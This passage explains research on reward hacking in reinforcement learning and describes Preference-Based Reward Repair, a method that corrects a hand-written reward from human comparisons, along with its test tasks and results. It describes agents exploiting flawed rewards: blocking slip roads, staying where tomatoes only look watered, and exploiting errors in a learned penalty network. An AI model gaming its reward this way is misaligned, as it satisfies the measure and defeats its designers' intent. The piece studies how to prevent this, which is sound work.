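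However, networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If all five put a small positive weight on speed, averaging them would still leave the arm spinning. Penalties for visiting states unlike the training data have also had mixed results. When Tien and colleagues trained a network to recognise such states and penalised the robot for visiting them, performance got worse, apparently because the RL algorithm exploited errors in that network too.

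But a robot that cautiously avoids whatever the data don't cover will miss better routes that nobody has tried, which methods like T-REX were meant to find.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Sometimes a programmer can write a reward function that is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep that function and learn only a correction. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), also needs a reference policy, which can be mediocre:

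1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is the hand-written one.
2. Ask a person to compare its trajectories with the reference policy's.
3. Learn a correction for each move, so that the hand-written reward plus the correction predicts the answers.
4. Return to step 1.

Step 3 usually has many solutions. Suppose a programmer gives a reward of 10 for reaching the door but forgets to penalise crossing the flowers. The robot crosses the flower bed, and the person prefers the reference policy's paved trip. The learner could explain this preference by penalising flowers or rewarding paving. A bonus of 2 for every move on the paving would fit, but a robot could then collect 18 by wandering there for ever, more than it could get by going to the door.

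PBRR therefore adds two penalties to the usual loss. One keeps the correction small on pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. The other keeps it small on the preferred trajectory of each wrongly ranked pair, so that most of the correction falls on the rejected one. Both penalties fade over time in case the programmer set some reward too low.

The tests used four tasks with known flaws:

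| Task | Flaw in the hand-written reward | Result of optimising it |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low |
| Insulin doses | Puts the cost of treatment first | Cheap treatment and poor health |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Self-driving cars block the slip road |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | The robot stays where they all look watered |

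After two corrections, PBRR did better than every alternative on three tasks and equalled the best alternative on traffic. By the end, it equalled or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch, on all tasks, and it outperformed its own reference policy. Learning a correction without the comparisons to the reference policy, or without the two penalties, worked less well. New agents could also learn from the repaired rewards, which addresses McKinney and colleagues' concern.

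These are averages of three runs in which a program used the true reward to generate the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved that the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy, but only for unlimited, error-free answers based on regret. The simulated answers were noisy and based on return. The method also needs a hand-written reward to start from, which nobody has for a chatbot's helpfulness.

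When the experimenters optimised the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair, performance held up in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse again in the insulin task.
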